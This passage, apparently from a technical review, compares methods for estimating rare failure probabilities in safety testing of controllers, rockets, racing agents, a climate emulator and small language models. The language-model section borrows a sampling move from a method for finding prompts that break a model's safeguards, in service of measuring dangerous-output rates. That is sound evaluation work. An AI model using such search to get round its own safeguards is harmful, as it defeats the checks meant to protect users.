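| Verified car controller | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket with stronger boosters | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket with weaker boosters | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing agent with attention | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing agent with world model | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

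The car controller is a small neural network that drives an underpowered car up a hill. Other researchers had proved that it always earns a reward above 90 from a range of starting positions if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random initial velocity, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the controller fell short of that reward about once in 60,000 runs.

The starts that fail form a thin, curved region that the chains explore badly without flows. Sinha and colleagues report that multilevel splitting and the ladder without flows did worse than plain simulation here. However, with 101,000 runs and this failure probability, plain simulation should have an error of 79 per cent, which is worse than the error of either method. Its reported error of 49 per cent was probably luck over ten trials. Neural bridge sampling has the lowest error whichever figure is used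 for plain simulation.

The two rockets must land within 15 metres of the centre of a pad, in wind determined by 100 random numbers. One rocket's boosters add 15 per cent of the main engine's thrust and the other's add 10 per cent, and stronger boosters leave less room for cargo. Neither design met the required failure rate of below 10⁻⁵, but only neural bridge sampling showed this with confidence for the design with stronger boosters. Most failures came from gusts at high and medium altitude.

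The two racing agents steer from images and earn almost the same average reward, 903 and 899. A run fails if its reward is 150 or less, and the 24 random inputs determine the shape of the track. The renderer gives no gradients, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a statistical surrogate to past runs and used its gradients. The agent with attention fails more than twice as often as the other and in two distinct ways, while the other fails in only one. The reference values come from two million plain runs, which contain only about 50 failures for the agent with attention and 19 for the other, so the table's errors for these agents include only the spread between trials.

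Sinha and colleagues note that the trained flows can also be used as importance samplers. Running a flow backward turns fresh normal noise into new disturbance sequences whose density is known exactly. A weighted average over these sequences would be unbiased, unlike the bridge estimate. They don't test this.

### One chain and a reciprocal

A single chain on the failure distribution is enough if the tester supplies a density v that is zero on every safe sequence. Averaging v/p over the failure distribution gives

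$$E_{\text{fail}}\left[\frac{v(x)}{p(x)}\right] = \int \frac{v(x)}{p(x)}\,\frac{p(x)}{P(\text{fail})}\,dx = \frac{1}{P(\text{fail})},$$

so the estimate of P(fail) is one over the chain's average of v/p, which is the harmonic mean of p/v. Gudmundsson and Hult (2012), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo for computing rare-event probabilities*, show that the relative variance is zero when v is the failure distribution itself.

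An importance-sampling proposal must reach every failure, while v may ignore some failures but must not exceed p by a large factor anywhere. A good proposal can therefore make a poor v. The proposal that worked well for the 25 pushes, with an average push of 0.8, has a relative variance of 4.5 per run. Restricted to failing runs and used as v, it has a relative variance of about 1,100 per independent state, because v/p grows as e^(0.8S) with the sum S and the variance comes mostly from failures with sums near 40. A sample of 1,000 failures typically has no sum above about 27, so the estimated failure probability tends to be nearly a fifth too high, while the spread of the observed values of v/p suggests an error of 8 per cent.

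The narrow normal density that worked badly for importance sampling works well here. When it is fitted to the sums of failing runs and cut off at the wall, the relative variance is only 0.33, so about 33 independent failures are enough for a 10 per cent error. But the tester has to know what share of the fitted density lies past the wall, which is 85 per cent in this case. With a black-box simulator, finding that share takes fresh runs, which removes much of the saving in runs.

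Gudmundsson and Hult avoid the difficulty by choosing a subset of the failures whose probability they can compute. They study sums of heavy-tailed steps, which usually cross a high threshold because of one huge step. Their v is the nominal model conditioned on the largest step alone crossing the threshold, and the relative variance shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. The pushes have no such convenient subset. We can compute the probability that every push is at least 0.8, which is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, but a chain would visit such a sequence about once in two trillion states. *Split Sampling* (2012) avoids the harmonic mean by treating the threshold as a random variable and giving more weight to lower thresholds.

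The reciprocal form gives an upper limit on P(fail), which is useful for a safety figure. Its estimate of 1/P(fail) is unbiased and non-negative, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20/P(fail) at most 5 per cent of the time. P(fail) is therefore below 20 times the reciprocal of that estimate with at least 95 per cent confidence, however heavy the estimate's tail. The same argument applied to an unbiased estimate of P(fail) gives only a lower limit. The upper limit is crude, and it requires the chain's states to be true draws from the failure distribution, which starting a chain at an arbitrary failure doesn't ensure.

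### Fitting a mixture to the chain's states

Nikbakht and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *A Direct Hamiltonian MCMC Approach for Reliability Estimation*, sample a softened target with a Hamiltonian chain and estimate its constant without further simulator runs. They multiply the nominal density by a weight ℓ(x), a normal density in the safety margin g(x), which is zero at the edge of failure and negative beyond it. They then fit a mixture of normal densities Q to the chain's N states and compute

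$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)\,\ell(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}, \qquad \hat P = \frac{C}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}}{\ell(x_i)}.$$

The simulator has already supplied ℓ at every state, and evaluating Q takes almost no time.

On an oscillator with a failure probability of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸, the estimates varied by 15 per cent with about 7,500 runs, compared with 70 to 77 per cent for subset simulation. On a problem with 101 random inputs and a failure probability of 1.11 × 10⁻⁷, they varied by 29 per cent, compared with 41 to 48 per cent for subset simulation. These comparisons count a run and the computation of its gradient together as one run. Nikbakht and Papakonstantinou say the method would not be competitive if the gradients had to be computed by numerical differences.

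They describe the estimate as unbiased, but the formula for C is exact only for draws from Q. The states are drawn from the softened target, so C is too large on average unless Q matches that target perfectly. Their results also show a bias, but in the other direction. On a problem with two failure regions and a true probability of 3.95 × 10⁻⁵, the average over 500 repetitions was 3.47 × 10⁻⁵, which is 12 per cent, or about eight standard errors, too low. On a problem with four regions, the average was 13 per cent too low with 2,900 runs and 4 per cent too low with 5,700.

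The weight may explain the shortfall, because it falls on both sides of the threshold, making severe failures rare in the sample. Suppose the tester of the 25 pushes measures the margin in standard deviations of the sum, so that ordinary runs are on average 4 away from failure. Nikbakht and Papakonstantinou suggest a width between 0.1 and 0.7 for the weight. At a width of 0.1, even 5,000 independent draws rarely go more than 0.3 past the threshold, and about a quarter of real failures lie beyond that point. The estimate would usually be about a quarter too low, and the tester could not detect the error from the sample. At 0.7 the problem nearly disappears, but only one draw in 90 fails.

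A later version, *Hamiltonian MCMC methods for estimating rare events probabilities in high-dimensional problems* (2020), replaces the Gaussian weight with an S-shaped one that levels off past the threshold, so severe failures keep their weight. *A Direct Importance Sampling-based Framework for Rare Event Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) extends the approach to non-Gaussian inputs.

### Rare outputs of a language model

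Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study how often a random input makes a small language model output a particular next token. They drew each input token independently from one of eight distributions, such as Spanish text or fragments of Python code. For models with one, two and four layers, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities. They picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each method about 65,000 model calls per target. Plain sampling would usually miss the target with that many calls.

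Their chain, Metropolis-Hastings importance sampling, targets p(x)e^(M(x)/τ), where M(x) is the model's score for the target token and τ is a temperature. Each step picks a random position in the input, computes the gradient of the score there, and draws a replacement token in proportion to its ordinary probability times e^(gradient/τ). The acceptance step corrects for the gradient's influence. This move comes from a method for finding prompts that break a model's safeguards. They ran 32 chains at once, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each, and did not count those steps toward the budget.

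The weights require the target's constant, and Wu and Hilton take it from the same states by the reciprocal formula. The estimate then reduces to

$$\hat P = \frac{\sum_i e^{-M(x_i)/\tau}\,\mathbf{1}\{x_i \text{ gives the target token}\}}{\sum_i e^{-M(x_i)/\tau}}.$$

The estimate is a weighted share of the chain's states, and it is consistent but biased. Its denominator depends on states with low scores, which the chain seldom visits. If the score were the sum of the 25 pushes and τ were 1, the chain's sums would centre on 25, while the denominator would depend mostly on sums around 0. Even 65,000 independent draws would rarely include a sum below about 4, so the estimate would typically be about five times too high. A higher τ reduces this error but produces fewer failures. Wu and Hilton tuned τ on more common tokens and report that most of the error in their experiments came from other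 steps.

They compared the chain with three other estimators:

- Independent-token importance sampling shifts each position's token distribution along the average gradient and draws fresh inputs. Its raw estimate is unbiased.
- Quadratic logit decomposition splits the model's final activations on ordinary inputs into two parts, treats them as independent, and recombines them into billions of artificial samples.
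- A simple baseline fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

The loss in the table is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate 3.8 times too low or about 11 times too high. The first column shows the best constant guess, a proxy for plain sampling.

| Layers | Constant | Normal fit | Logit decomposition | Independent tokens | Markov chain |
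|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

The chain does best on the largest model, probably because tokens there interact in ways that independent shifts can't reproduce. Its loss ranges from 0.55 on one input distribution to 2.30 on another.

These losses are lower than a safety tester could expect, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a three-parameter curve fitted to the other tokens in the same group, whose true probabilities they knew. A tester estimating the rate of a dangerous output would have no true probabilities to fit the curve to. The adjustment also biases the scored values, even for independent-token sampling.

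All the sampling methods need to find at least one input that causes the output. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash value, but its probability is easy to work out by treating the hash as random. For this reason they are still interested in methods that extrapolate from activations, although these did worse in the tests. The experiments cover only single-token outputs, while the dangerous behaviour of a real system would usually involve long texts or actions.

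### A probability from a diffusion model

The diffusion samplers described earlier generate failures but don't estimate their probability. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) introduces DireSMC, which does both. It starts with a population of samples of pure noise and steers each one toward the rare event while the network removes the noise. Steering makes some paths more likely than under the unsteered model, so each step multiplies the sample's weight by a correction that needs no extra network calls. When a few samples hold most of the weight, DireSMC resamples the population and moves the copies with a few MCMC steps. To estimate the event's probability, it divides the final weight of each sample that reaches the event by the smooth reward that steered it, counts every other sample as zero, and averages over the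 whole population.

Subedi and colleagues tested the method on a climate emulator, a diffusion model trained on the output of a physical climate model. The event was a very hot, very dry July in the region of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. They used 1,024 members and 16 repetitions, and took reference values from about ten million plain samples.

| Reference probability | Estimate divided by reference | Spread between repetitions | Speed-up over plain sampling |
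|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10⁻³ | 0.97 | 7% | 9 times |
| 2.12 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 | 11% | 47 times |
| 1.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.04 | 8% | 1,413 times |

The speed-ups account for the extra computing that steering needs. Together with the spreads, they imply that a steered sample takes roughly seven or eight times as much computing as a plain one. At the rarest level, the reference itself has an error of about 8 per cent because it is based on about 140 events.

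Subedi and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any steering reward, even with adaptive resampling. The proof requires MCMC moves that preserve each intermediate target exactly, but their moves do so only approximately. More importantly, the estimate is unbiased for the distribution that the network samples in a finite number of denoising steps. The network's probability for an event can differ from the real one, and in their tests the error from finite steps grew as the event became rarer. A tester who replaced the nominal model with a learned network would get an accurate failure probability for the network's disturbances, but those disturbances may be inaccurate in the rare cases that cause failures.
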